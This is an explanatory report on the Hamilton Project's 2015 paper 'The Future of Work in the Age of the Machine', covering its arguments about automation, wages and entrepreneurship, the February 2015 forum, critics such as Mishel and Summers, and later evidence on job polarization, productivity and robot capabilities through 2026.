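# The Hamilton Project's 2015 Paper "The Future of Work in the Age of the Machine"

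## The paper, its authors and the debate it entered

*The Future of Work in the Age of the Machine*, by Melissa Kearney, Brad Hershbein and David Boddy, is an eight-page paper about how computers and automation might affect jobs and wages in the United States. They wrote it for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit research organization in Washington. The Hamilton Project released it on February 16, 2015, three days before holding a public event on the same subject. It is labeled a "framing paper", a short paper that lays out a policy question ahead of an event and draws mostly on existing research.

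The paper's argument fills six pages, followed by a page of references and a page on the Project's aims and advisers. One of its two charts shows how much computing power a dollar bought between 1980 and 2010, using data from the economist William Nordhaus. The other shows years of schooling at age 30 for Americans born between 1876 and 1982, using data from the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. Neither chart measures how automation affected jobs or pay, and the authors offer no new estimate of that effect. They reviewed nineteen works by other people and concluded, cautiously, that technology "might be playing an especially important role" in widening wage gaps. They concluded more firmly that a good outcome would take a major commitment to education and to business innovation. Readers who want to test these claims need to consult the research the paper cites and what economists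 have found since.

### The Hamilton Project and the authors

The Project dates from April 2006. Its founders include Robert Rubin, a former Treasury Secretary, and Roger Altman, a former Deputy Treasury Secretary, according to the Brookings Institution's *The Hamilton Project at Brookings Announces New Leadership Team*. Rubin and Altman wrote the founding white paper, *An Economic Strategy to Advance Opportunity, Prosperity, and Growth* (2006), with Jason Bordoff and Peter Orszag, who became the Project's first director. The Project is named after Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary.

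When the Project launched, the Brookings Institution (2006) listed the judgments behind it: growth is stronger and lasts longer when most people share in it, economic security and growth can support each other, and effective government can raise growth. The founders worried about large budget deficits and too little investment, and they promised proposals in four areas, including "education and work" and "innovation and infrastructure". The 2015 paper may be right to recommend more education and more business creation, but these recommendations fit priorities the Project had set nine years earlier, well before it took up the subject of smart machines.

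Kearney was the Project's director when the paper came out, a post she held from 2013 to 2015 according to The Hamilton Project, and split her time between it and the economics faculty of the University of Maryland. She studies poverty, inequality and social policy. Hershbein's curriculum vitae (2026) lists two posts for the period, visiting fellow at the Hamilton Project and economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research in Kalamazoo, Michigan. Boddy later co-wrote another Project publication, *Nine Facts about the Great Recession and Tools for Fighting the Next Downturn* (2016), with Schanzenbach, Nunn and colleagues.

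The paper reports the views of some of the Project's own advisers. The Project's advisory council in 2015 included Lawrence Summers, the Harvard economist and former Treasury Secretary, and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Kearney and her co-authors cite Summers for the warning that software can displace workers even in the new industries it creates. They cite Thiel for nearly the opposite complaint, that innovation has stalled in fields such as energy and pharmaceuticals. Katz, whose work with Goldin is the basis for the paper's account of education, also sat on the council, as did senior executives of Google and Facebook. The paper is therefore to some extent a survey of insiders' views, but it does not present a single official position. The advisers disagreed with one another, and Summers publicly attacked the emphasis on training three days after the release.

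### The American economy in early 2015

The recession of December 2007 to June 2009 was the most severe in the United States since the Second World War. Schanzenbach and colleagues show that output fell by more than 4 percent and took nearly four years to recover, about twice as long as after the recession of 1981–82. Workers with little schooling lost the most. By December 2009, the share of men without a high school diploma who had a job had dropped by more than 13 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for men with a four-year degree. Because a slump, like automation, destroys low-skilled jobs first, weak employment in the years after 2009 was by itself little evidence of automation's effects.

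Pay had been a problem since long before the recession. Kearney and colleagues put the rise in the median male worker's wage at just 3 percent between 1979 and 2014 (the Census Bureau report they cite covers incomes in 2013). The Roosevelt Institute's *Technology and the Future of Work* (2015), a survey of the debate published that April, gives median household income as $51,017 in 2012, slightly below the inflation-adjusted $51,681 of 1989. On the day of the event, the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, published figures showing that wages had fallen or stagnated across almost the whole wage distribution in 2013 and 2014, as Pathe (2015) reported for PBS in *Will your job exist in the future*.

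### "The Second Machine Age"

*The Second Machine Age* (2014), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the MIT Sloan School of Management, brought technology to the center of this discussion. Pathe called it the inspiration for both the paper and the event. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that digital technology does for mental work what the steam engine did for physical work, and that the resulting wealth will not necessarily reach most people.

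Brynjolfsson and McAfee laid out the evidence a few months after the event in *The Great Decoupling*, an interview with Bernstein and Raman (2015). They tracked four American series: output per person, labor productivity (output per hour worked), the number of jobs, and median household income. For more than three decades after the Second World War, all four rose at almost the same pace. Median income growth began to falter in the 1980s, and by 2015 the median household earned less than in 1998. Private-sector job growth also weakened, even in the expansion of the 2000s, while output and productivity kept rising. Brynjolfsson and McAfee call this separation the Great Decoupling.

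In their slides for the event, *The Future of Work in the Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) sort the winners and losers into three pairs. Skilled workers gain on unskilled ones, because computers take over clerical and production work while raising the output of engineers and designers. Owners of capital gain on wage earners; labor's share of national income fell sharply after 2000 as profits rose. Superstars gain on everyone else, because a digital product costs almost nothing to copy and ship, so the best one can take most of a market that once supported many sellers. Between 1995 and 2007, the top 0.01 percent of Americans increased their share of national income from 3 to 6 percent. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that there is "no economic law" that everyone benefits from technical progress. In an interview for McKinsey Quarterly's *The Great Decoupling*, Brynjolfsson allowed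 that even a majority might end up worse off.

The decoupling of median income from productivity is a pattern in the data that could have several causes. Productivity is an average, while median income is that of the household in the middle, so the two will diverge whenever income shifts to the top or from wages to profits. Brynjolfsson attributed the decoupling to technology, arguing that the middle class had also hollowed out in Germany and Sweden, which had quite different social policies, and that this pointed to a common force. But all of these countries also traded with low-wage countries, and Brynjolfsson cited an estimate that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing jobs. Productivity was also at a record level, yet its growth had slowed by the mid-2000s, as Brynjolfsson acknowledged, and had stayed low. Brynjolfsson and his co-author answered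 that statistics miss free goods such as Wikipedia and that new technologies take decades to raise productivity.

The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had made a bolder forecast, estimating that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation over the next two decades. The Roosevelt Institute called this a "headline-making number", but Kearney and her co-authors did not use it.

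### The terms of the debate

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks, since most jobs combine several. A machine is a *substitute* for workers when it does their tasks, as a self-checkout machine does a cashier's. It is a *complement* when it makes their remaining tasks more valuable. For example, fast data analysis makes an engineer who can act on the results worth more to an employer. A *routine task* follows rules explicit enough to program. Payroll processing is routine in this sense, but clearing tables in a crowded restaurant was not in 2015, even if it was dull, because nobody could write down the rules for doing it.

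*Skill-biased technical change* is the idea that new technology raises the demand for educated workers relative to others. Economists infer it from the number of graduates and their relative pay. College enrollment in the United States more than doubled between 1960 and 1980, which, other things equal, should have lowered graduates' relative wages. But from the early 1980s, graduates' pay rose faster than other workers'. Since the supply of graduates and their relative wages both rose, demand for them must have risen faster than supply. Showing that computers caused this shift in demand takes a further argument.

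Later writers added two terms to describe what happened to the middle of the job market, which a simple shift in favor of educated workers does not capture. *Job polarization* means that employment grows in high-paid and low-paid occupations while the share in middle-paid ones shrinks, as when there are more managers and care workers but fewer bookkeepers. *Wage polarization* means that wages grow faster at the top and bottom of the distribution than in the middle, as when managers and care workers get larger raises than bookkeepers. One can occur without the other. For example, if enough displaced bookkeepers look for care work, care jobs can multiply without a rise in pay.

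The remaining terms are measures. The *college wage premium* is the percentage by which graduates' earnings exceed those of workers without a bachelor's degree, so if graduates average $1,500 a week and the others $1,000, the premium is 50 percent. *Prime-age* means aged 25 to 54, a range that leaves out most students and retirees. *Labor-force participation* is the share of a population that is working or looking for work. The *non-employed share* is the share without a job, including those looking for one. If 84 of 100 prime-age men work, 4 are looking for work and 12 are doing neither, participation is 88 percent and the non-employed share is 16 percent. Summers (2015), in *The Future of Work*, gave that same 16 percent figure for American men at the time, compared with about 6 percent when he was a student.

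### The forum of February 19, 2015

The event, called the forum from here on, took place on a Thursday morning at the National Press Club in Washington, and C-SPAN broadcast it. The Hamilton Project's event page, *The future of work in the age of the machine* (2015), gives this program:

| Time | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Welcome | Robert Rubin |
| 9:40 | Framing remarks | Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, after an introduction by Roger Altman |
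| 10:00 | Roundtable: The Future of Jobs | Erik Brynjolfsson, David Autor, Aneesh Chopra, Lawrence Summers; facilitator Melissa Kearney |
| 11:25 | Roundtable: The Future of Business Innovation | Andrew McAfee, John Haltiwanger, Arati Prabhakar; facilitator Laura Tyson |

Autor is an MIT economist known for work on tasks and job polarization. Chopra had been chief technology officer at the White House and then co-founded Hunch Analytics, a data company. Haltiwanger, of the University of Maryland, studies how firms open and close. Prabhakar ran DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Tyson taught at Berkeley's business school and sat on the Project's advisory council.

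All seven panelists except Chopra and Prabhakar had work in the paper's reference list, and Autor had commented on a draft. The paper also cites the bluntest attack on the technology explanation, "Don't Blame the Robots" (2013) by Heidi Shierholz, Lawrence Mishel and John Schmitt, but none of the three was on a panel.

Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* preserves the Project's running commentary on Twitter. Rubin opened by asking whether technology would lead to a life with less work and more leisure, and whether the fall in new business formation mattered. Brynjolfsson and McAfee then listed abilities that still seemed uniquely human in 2005, including language and fine motor control, and gave examples of machines beginning to match them, such as Apple's voice assistant Siri and a computer's progress at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. On the business panel, Haltiwanger connected the two halves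 of the morning by noting that a less dynamic economy is worse at absorbing workers displaced by technology. Prabhakar objected to people using "technology" to mean only information technology.

### Where readers split

The organizers probably expected a debate over whether machines complement workers or replace them, according to *The future of work in the second machine age is up to us*, a commentary published the following week by Equitable Growth, a research group concerned with inequality. The sharper disagreement was over whether technology was causing wages to diverge at all. Kearney and her co-authors thought it might be an especially important cause, alongside globalization and weaker unions. Summers and Autor both raised facts on stage that fit badly with that explanation, and Mishel and others blamed economic policy.

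Readers also disagreed about whether education was the remedy, and knowing what was to blame does not settle that question. Someone can accept everything in *The Second Machine Age* and still doubt that degrees will help much, because more graduates would do little directly about the gap between capital and labor or between superstars and everyone else. More schooling might also raise a worker's pay even if trade or policy caused the original damage. Kearney asked the jobs panel whether enough people could acquire the skills to prosper. Chopra was hopeful, but Summers called the focus on training "an evasion". Within weeks, Hershbein, Kearney and Summers had published a calculation of how more college degrees would affect men's earnings, which this report calls the simulation.

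## What the paper argues about machines, jobs and new businesses

Kearney and colleagues begin by writing that American productivity has grown substantially since the 1970s, but the median male worker's wage rose by just 3 percent "from 1979 to 2014". Much of the rest of the paper is about how machines could make a country richer without raising a typical worker's pay, so the wage figure needs checking first.

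### The 3 percent figure

The paper's source for this claim is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income and Poverty in the United States*, whose data stop at 2013. The "2014" probably comes from the survey date, since the Bureau collected the 2013 incomes in 2014. Kearney and colleagues do not name the series they used, but only one of the two for men fits. It covers all male workers, including part-time and part-year workers, and shows median annual earnings up 3.1 percent after inflation. Men who worked full-time all year earned slightly less in 2013 than in 1979.

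The figure describes annual earnings, which depend on hours and weeks worked as well as the rate of pay. The Hamilton Project (2023) noted that wages can be hourly, daily, weekly or annual, and that the differences can matter. The weekly figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *Real median weekly earnings of full-time workers, by gender and race, 1979–2013* are also flat.

| Median earnings, adjusted for inflation | 1979 | Later year | Change |
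|---|---|---|---|
| All male workers, annual | $38,720 | $39,903 (2013) | +3.1% |
| Men working full-time all year, annual | $50,878 | $50,033 (2013) | −1.7% |
| Men working full-time, weekly | $858 | $854 (2012) | −0.5% |
| Women working full-time all year, annual | $30,355 | $39,157 (2013) | +29.0% |

The result also depends on the years chosen. The paper's series would have shown a fall of 0.7 percent if it had stopped at 2012, and a rise of 8.6 percent if it had stopped at 1999. The Economic Policy Institute's *Modest Income Growth in 2013 Puts Slight Dent* starts from 1973 instead, which gives full-time men a loss of 4.6 percent. On any of these measures, men's pay changed little in three or four decades, so "stagnation" is a fair description. But full-time women's earnings rose by 29 percent over the same period. Anyone who blames technology for stagnant pay has to explain why it hurt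 men so much more than women, or what else raised women's pay.

### How cheaper goods can create jobs

The history in the paper begins with the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed mechanized looms in the early nineteenth century and lost their jobs anyway. In *"The Future of Work" has a Chequered Past*, Tom Walker, blogging as Sandwichman (2015), called this story a fable and asked why the Hamilton Project did not rely on documents from living memory.

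Kearney and colleagues give the standard economists' reply to the Luddites, that the amount of work is not fixed. When a machine cuts the labor needed to make each unit of a product, the price falls, people buy more, and the maker needs workers to produce the extra units. Whether the industry ends up with more or fewer workers depends on how much sales rise.

A carmaker with 1,000 workers who each build 10 cars a year makes 10,000 cars in all. If a new assembly line doubles output to 20 cars per worker and the price drops, sales have to double to 20,000 to keep all 1,000 workers employed. The company needs 1,500 workers if sales triple to 30,000, but only 750 if sales rise by half to 15,000.

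The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the general rule for how rising productivity affects the number of jobs in an industry. It depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In a competitive industry with steady wages, a 1 percent rise in output per worker cuts the price by about 1 percent, so sales rise by about ε percent. Since each worker now makes 1 percent more, the number of jobs changes by roughly ε − 1 percent. Jobs therefore grow by half a percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and shrink by half a percent if it is 0.5. The rule assumes that machines make workers more productive and do not replace them outright, which Bessen considers the usual case.

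The paper's example, the Model T, fits the optimistic version. According to Transport Geography's *Cost and Production of Ford Vehicles, 1908-1924*, Ford built 10,000 in 1908 at about $950 each, and 2 million in 1924 at $300. Because output rose 200-fold, Ford could have cut its workforce only if each worker had become more than 200 times as productive. Rising incomes probably also helped sales, but the price cut clearly brought in many buyers.

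But industries do not stay in this phase. Bessen finds that output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. By the later twentieth century people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. Production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and those in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Trade explains some of that loss, particularly since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the longer decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand.

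Kearney and colleagues argue that even if the assembly line had cut jobs in car production, its overall effect on employment was very likely positive, because cheap transport created work elsewhere, for instance in tourism. They also cite farming, which fell from 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000 with no long-term rise in unemployment. The farmers' grandchildren became programmers and radiology technicians. The optimistic argument therefore depends on people finding work in a different industry from the one that automated.

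At the forum, Summers used lighting as an example. Candle-making was a major industry in the 1800s, but lighting has since become so cheap that it hardly matters to the economy, and people want only so much of it. Summers put the productivity gain at "about a ten-fold increase" every decade for a century, which compounds to a factor of ten billion and is best taken loosely. The price data are more useful. With 1983 prices set at 100, the index for a television stood at 6, while the indexes for a year at university and a day in hospital were both around 600. A sector that machines make very efficient shrinks as a share of spending, and Summers hinted that most future jobs would be in the sectors that stay expensive, which is reassuring only as long as machines cannot do those jobs too.

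### Why computers might be different

Kearney and colleagues suggest that computing might break the historical pattern because it has advanced faster than any technology since the Industrial Revolution and can reach almost every industry. Its breadth seems more important than its speed. A displaced farmhand could move to a car factory because tractors could not do factory work. If software spreads through old and new industries alike, displaced workers may have no industry to move to, which is why the paper cites Summers's earlier warning that software can displace people even from the jobs it creates.

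Falling computing costs give employers a motive to automate. Computing power per dollar has risen so much that the paper charts it on a scale from 1 to 100 million, with each gridline ten times the one below. Businesses responded by buying more of it. Information processing equipment and software rose from 8 percent of private nonresidential investment in 1950 to more than 30 percent in 2012. Neither number is evidence of lost jobs. An accounting program counts as the same investment whether it replaces a clerk or makes an accountant more productive. The paper's most direct evidence of displacement is a poll of Americans aged 25 to 54 without jobs, in which 37 percent of those who wanted a job said technology was one reason they did not have one. The poll is good evidence of worry, but people often cannot tell whether they lost their job because of a machine, a foreign competitor or a recession.

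The experts the paper cites disagree widely about what comes next. The economist Tyler Cowen expects a highly skilled elite of about a tenth of the population to prosper by working with machines, while everyone else's wages stagnate or fall. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts that computing is as transformative as electrification or cars, or perhaps even indoor plumbing. Thiel's complaint that innovation has stalled is similar. Cowen is concerned with who gains from rapid progress, while Gordon questions whether the progress is all that large. If Gordon is right, computers should not have raised or lowered wages very much.

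Kearney and colleagues do not settle the matter before returning to the falling price of computing. They also guess that self-driving cars and 3D printing "may be ubiquitous in a decade", but neither was ubiquitous by 2026.

### What machines could not do in 2015

Kearney and colleagues write that computers were good at highly routine tasks, such as retrieving information or repeating a precise movement, but bad at nonroutine physical movement, abstract tasks, recognizing images and language, and dealing with people in person. They therefore predict that robots "will have a hard time" replacing workers in food service, cleaning and caregiving. Following Autor, they add that computers were very far from creativity, intuition, persuasion and imaginative problem-solving, and might never achieve them.

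Autor also argues that because a job is made up of many tasks, automating some of them usually raises the value of the rest. An architect whose software produces drawings in an hour can spend the week on design and serve more clients. But the architect earns more from this only if few other people can do the design work. The paper makes the same observation about cleaning and care jobs, which people do better than machines but which pay little, partly because there is "no shortage of workers to fill them".

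The paper presented as current a list of limits that the forum's main speakers, Brynjolfsson and McAfee, considered ten years out of date. Three days after the paper came out, they showed the forum a slide labeled as the state of understanding in 2005, and it had nearly the same entries: mobility and fine motor control, language and complex communication, pattern matching and unstructured problem-solving.

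### How the list looks in late 2026

Language and vision no longer belong on that list, because AI systems in everyday commercial use hold conversations, translate, and describe photographs. Those abilities cover most of what "recognition" meant in 2015.

Machines can now also do imaginative problem-solving, at least in mathematics and computer science. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a certain type of logical formula. The algorithm refutes a central conjecture that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of it with no human input. OpenAI, a rival company, refuted the same conjecture with its own AI that month and released a machine-checked proof,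 as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This is hard to describe as anything but original problem-solving, and Autor's "may never get there" has proved wrong on this point. Progress in persuasion and intuition is harder to measure.

Robots still do poorly at ordinary chores that require physical dexterity. Researchers now train general-purpose robot "policies", programs that turn camera images into movements. In *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026), the best policy removed the dirt completely in 60 percent of trials. Its success rate was 70 percent when faint residue was allowed, and 90 percent when a person could also reposition a stuck robot once. That is not reliable enough to replace a human cleaner, but a robot that needs occasional help might still be useful to one.

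Kitchen tasks, the closest of these tests to food service, are harder. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) reports that three robot policies succeeded in 18 to 36 percent of first attempts across 50 simulated household tasks, and in 27 to 43 percent when the system could try to recover from its mistakes. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), every method tried had a success rate of zero at loading a simulated dishwasher.

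One recurring cause of failure is novelty. In tests of humanoid robots, *LocoManiLab* (2026) found that even the policy that did best on unfamiliar tasks succeeded 25.2 percent of the time on them, compared with 80.2 percent on tasks it had trained on. Another cause is poor spatial understanding. No policy in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) passed 30 percent on any task, and success fell to zero when the object was inside a container. The last step is also often the hardest. One policy in *X2Real* (2026) regularly got through the early stages of its tabletop tasks but finished under 5 percent of them, and success rates were near zero for jobs such as plugging in a charger. These results all concern handling objects, so they provide little evidence about moving a frail person safely, which care work also involves.

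The prediction about cleaning, food service and care has held up for more than eleven years, but much of the reasoning behind it has not. Kearney and colleagues expected eyesight, communication and dexterity to protect these workers together, but most of the protection now comes from dexterity. Abstract, well-paid jobs look less protected than they did then. Those jobs are not necessarily vanishing, because Autor's argument about bundled tasks still applies as long as some part of the job needs a person, but the bundle is getting smaller.

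### The pattern of the 1990s

The paper uses the same division of tasks to explain changes in the American job market in the 1990s. Computers were best at the routine work in the middle of the market, so employers needed fewer clerks and machine operators. Computers complemented abstract work at the top, because managers and engineers could do more when information cost less. They had little effect on manual and personal work at the bottom, though they sometimes made it more productive. The result was job polarization, which also appeared in several other Western economies. American wages polarized in the same decade.

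Kearney and colleagues describe this pattern as "consistent with" the technology explanation, which is about as strong a claim as it supports. They note that weaker unions and expanding trade were also hurting less-skilled workers in those years, and they acknowledge that job and wage polarization stopped moving together after 2000.

The economist Brad DeLong thought the pattern might well return. People doing fairly simple mental work on assembly lines and in office cubicles had once earned a middle-class living. In *The Intellectual War Over the Rise of the Machines Continues*, a post he wrote for Equitable Growth the day before the forum, DeLong asked whether janitors, home health aides and cafeteria workers could do the same if the pattern returned. He did not know, and thought any answer would be more complicated than making it easier to form a union. The Hamilton Project paper does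 not address this question, although it predicts that those jobs will survive.

### New businesses and the remaining proposals

In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that people who create new products, services and business models will gain more than either ordinary workers or owners of capital. Kearney and colleagues infer that the average American's prospects depend partly on entrepreneurs, because workers have a better chance of sharing in the gains if new and better businesses put the technology to use. This inference is less certain than it seems, because in the superstar markets that Brynjolfsson and McAfee also describe, the winning company may not need many employees.

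"The Future of Work in the Age of the Machine" cites evidence about new businesses that was worrying at the time. Ian Hathaway and Robert Litan had documented a decline in new firm formation over several decades. Haltiwanger, Hathaway and Javier Miranda had found a sustained fall in *business dynamism*, the process by which more competitive firms replace less competitive ones, even in high technology. New business applications have since risen, from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.5 million in 2023, according to federal statistics, with a jump during the pandemic. But an application is only a request for a tax number, and many applicants never hire anyone, so the jump does not by itself show that dynamism has recovered.

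The paper's only remedies for these problems, listed in a single sentence, are sound fiscal and economic policies, smart regulation, robust investment in infrastructure, and immigration policies that attract talented people. It does not name a regulation to change, an amount to invest or a type of visa to expand. The proposals are hard to test or even disagree with, since almost nobody would oppose "smart" regulation.

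DeLong, a self-described member of the "Rubin wing" of the Democratic Party and so not a hostile reader, was "very skeptical indeed" of entrepreneurship as a remedy. In a post for Equitable Growth, DeLong argued that machines would make labor abundant and a worldwide glut of savings would make capital abundant, while places inside the organizations that put the robots to work and own the brands would stay scarce. Encouraging people to start companies is supposed to open up those places, but DeLong doubted that tax credits for small businesses, incubators or mentoring would do it, and called "fostering innovation" a placeholder for policies that nobody had yet imagined. The complaint about vagueness is fair, although the paper does not propose those particular measures and DeLong agreed with the Project about public investment.

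The vagueness matters most for people whom neither schooling nor new companies would help. Kearney and colleagues call it a "pressing question" what society is prepared to do for those who cannot command a high wage because they lack skills or there are not enough jobs. But they propose no program for these people, whether a wage subsidy, income support, public employment or a change to the minimum wage.

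## Was technology to blame? The critics' case and the later evidence

Many critics attacked a stronger claim than Kearney and colleagues made. The paper says only that technology "might" be especially important, alongside trade and weaker unions, and does not estimate its share. It also does not blame technology for the slow recovery after 2009 or the soaring incomes of the top 1 percent. Almost any evidence is compatible with "might", so the more important question is how large technology's effect was compared with those of trade and weaker unions.

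The causes also overlap. Autor told the forum to think of globalization and technology as working hand in hand, according to tweets preserved by Equitable Growth. If a company can run a factory in China only because computing and communications are cheap, economists could attribute the lost American jobs to either one.

### Did polarization end in 2000?

Lawrence Mishel, then president of the Economic Policy Institute, attacked the paper in The American Prospect on the eve of the forum. The paper's main evidence that computers had reshaped the job market was the polarization of the 1990s, which Mishel said had stopped around 2000. Since then, high-wage occupations had not increased their share of employment, and only occupations in the bottom third by pay had grown. Autor, who had done much to popularize the idea of polarization, had reached the same conclusion. Kearney and her co-authors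 report this finding, but Mishel called that a "courtesy acknowledgment" that did not change their story. He blamed flat pay on employers' power over wages, which policymakers had increased by weakening unions and labor standards and by tolerating high unemployment.

The complaint about the paper's conclusions is fair. Kearney and her co-authors write that the 2000s raise questions about whether job polarization will continue, but they recommend much the same policies as they would have if it had continued.

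Mishel's dating is less well supported. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, sorted occupations into low-, middle- and high-paid groups and tracked each group's share of employment. They found strong polarization between 2000 and 2010, when the low- and high-paid groups both made large gains, and weaker polarization until 2016, when it stopped. From 2016 to 2022 the low- and middle-paid groups each lost about 2 percentage points and the high-paid group gained slightly more than 4. DeLong had thought polarization might return, but by 2022 employers were adding jobs mainly in high-paid occupations.

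The disagreement about the 2000s probably stems from how researchers group occupations. Autor's chart ranks 100 narrow groups by wage and shows growth only near the bottom between 1999 and 2007. Mishel and Josh Bivens reprint it in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on*.

The dispute over who was losing depended just as much on how jobs were grouped. The National Journal's *Robots vs the Underclass* (2015), published eight days after the forum, argued that automation mostly threatened people who earned under $35,000 and had only a high school education, and that the middle class was doing fairly well. Nine of the ten jobs that Autor and the economist David Dorn considered easiest to computerize were low-skill and low-wage. The article also drew on the economist Stephen Rose, who classed factory production as low-skilled work that unions had made well paid.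 By Rose's count, low-skill jobs fell from 39 to 29 percent of the total between 1967 and 2007, while middle-skill jobs fell only from 39 to 36 percent. Autor classed the same factory jobs as middle-skilled, so he saw a larger decline in middle-skill work.

The fall in low-paid employment after 2016 fits the National Journal's forecast, but the cause may be different. Deming and his co-authors think low-paid service jobs stopped growing mainly because wages rose and workers became harder to find, which would be much better for these workers than being replaced by machines.

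Mishel and Bivens also deny that polarization could explain wages even if it had continued. They point out that low-paid occupations grew fastest after 1999, yet wages near the bottom rose only about 2 percent by 2016, compared with about 4 percent in the middle and 17 to 23 percent near the top. This objection assumes that employers' demand caused the growth in low-paid jobs. If displaced clerks and machinists were instead crowding into those jobs, employment there would grow while pay stagnated, which is roughly what happened. Their stronger objection is that most wage inequality is between people in the same occupation, which shifts in employment between occupations cannot explain.

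### Slow change and slow productivity

Autor gave the forum a broader reason for doubt, which Mike Konczal transcribed the next day in the Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015). He said many economy-wide figures did not show change as rapid as Brynjolfsson and McAfee described. Productivity was growing slowly, and much of the job growth of the previous 15 years had been in personal services that require little education. Highly skilled workers were, if anything, moving into less skilled jobs. He still thought technology mattered, and went on to argue that people neglect how often it complements workers.

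Later measurements support Autor on the pace of change. Deming and his co-authors calculate "churn" by adding up how much each occupation group's share of employment changed over a decade. For instance, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points. By this measure, 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period since 1880. Mishel and Bivens get a similar result using 250 narrower occupations. They find that 13.2 percent of employment shifted between occupations in the 1970s, compared with 6.3 percent between 2000 and 2010. Change seems to have sped up since. Deming dates the acceleration to 2019 in the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025), although the pandemic makes it hard to know how much of it technology caused.

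Summers argued that slow productivity growth counted against the whole technology explanation. He called the productivity figures for the previous dozen years "dismal". Technology should raise productivity whether it replaces workers or helps them. If a supermarket uses 100 hours of staff time to serve 1,000 customers and self-checkout machines cut that to 80 hours, each hour of work serves 12.5 customers instead of 10, a gain of 25 percent. Machines that only make cashiers faster also raise the number of customers served per hour. If technology is replacing or helping workers on a large scale, the effect should be visible in the national figures.

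Mishel and Bivens later compiled the figures by period:

| Average growth per year | Output per hour | IT hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 3.3% | 10.6% | – |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 12.9% | 16.4% |
| 1995–2002 | 3.3% | 15.6% | 16.3% |
| 2002–2007 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| 2007–2016 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

The critics conclude that automation was slowing down just as people began to panic about it, and the last two rows of the table support this. They add that pay did best when automation was fast, since the late 1990s brought the best across-the-board wage growth in a generation. But the second row does not fit this pattern, because business investment in hardware and software grew quickly between 1973 and 1995 while typical wages stagnated. Only the productivity column supports their claim for that period.

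Summers was willing to accept the objection that technology takes a long time to produce gains, but he said this was inconsistent with the belief that technology had already put many people out of work. A store installing a new checkout system needs its cashiers until the system runs, as well as people to set it up, so employment should rise first and fall later. In 2015 the United States had many people without jobs, but no installation boom or productivity surge.

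Productivity growth often lags behind a new technology because firms spend years reorganizing around it before output picks up, a pattern economists call a "J-curve". Deming and his co-authors give the example of electricity. Edison invented the light bulb in 1879, but only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting twenty years later, and factories had electrified only half their capacity by the early 1920s. A J-curve would explain the weak productivity figures, but it makes the missing jobs harder to explain, because firms should be hiring while they reorganize.

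The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest another way technology could displace workers without raising national productivity. "So-so" technologies, such as automated checkout, replace workers but save so little money that they create few jobs elsewhere. The store's output per hour still rises because its employees serve the same customers in fewer hours. But national productivity could stay flat if the displaced cashiers moved to jobs where they produced less, such as low-paid service work. That fits Autor's remark about where jobs were growing, and it could hold down wages. It does not explain why people would be out of work altogether, because people without jobs work no hours and so do not lower average output per hour.

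Summers's argument also assumes that nothing else was holding productivity back, which is doubtful so soon after a deep recession. It works well against the idea that machines were causing mass joblessness in 2015, but is much weaker against the idea that they had slowly affected relative wages since the 1980s.

Summers had used retailing to illustrate the argument, and he later found the pattern there that had been missing in 2015, with jobs disappearing while productivity grew quickly. Retail sales jobs held steady at about 7.5 percent of employment from 2003 to 2013, then fell to 5.7 percent by 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs while the economy added more than 19 million. Retail productivity growth was below average from 2007 to 2013, then rose to between 4 and 5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent across all sectors. Deming and his co-authors think online retailing is the likely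 cause, and note that it also created jobs for delivery drivers and warehouse workers. Technology can clearly displace workers on a large scale, and in retail the displacement was visible in the productivity figures.

Productivity growth across the economy has improved but not surged. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In March 2026 it put average growth over the current business cycle at 2.2 percent a year. Both figures are well above the 1.3 percent of 2007–2016, but about a third below the pace of the late-1990s boom. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher number because it reports one quarter's growth at an annual rate, which is volatile. On Summers's reasoning, these figures allow for more displacement than in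 2015, but they do not yet show a wave of it across the economy.

### What Summers did and did not reject

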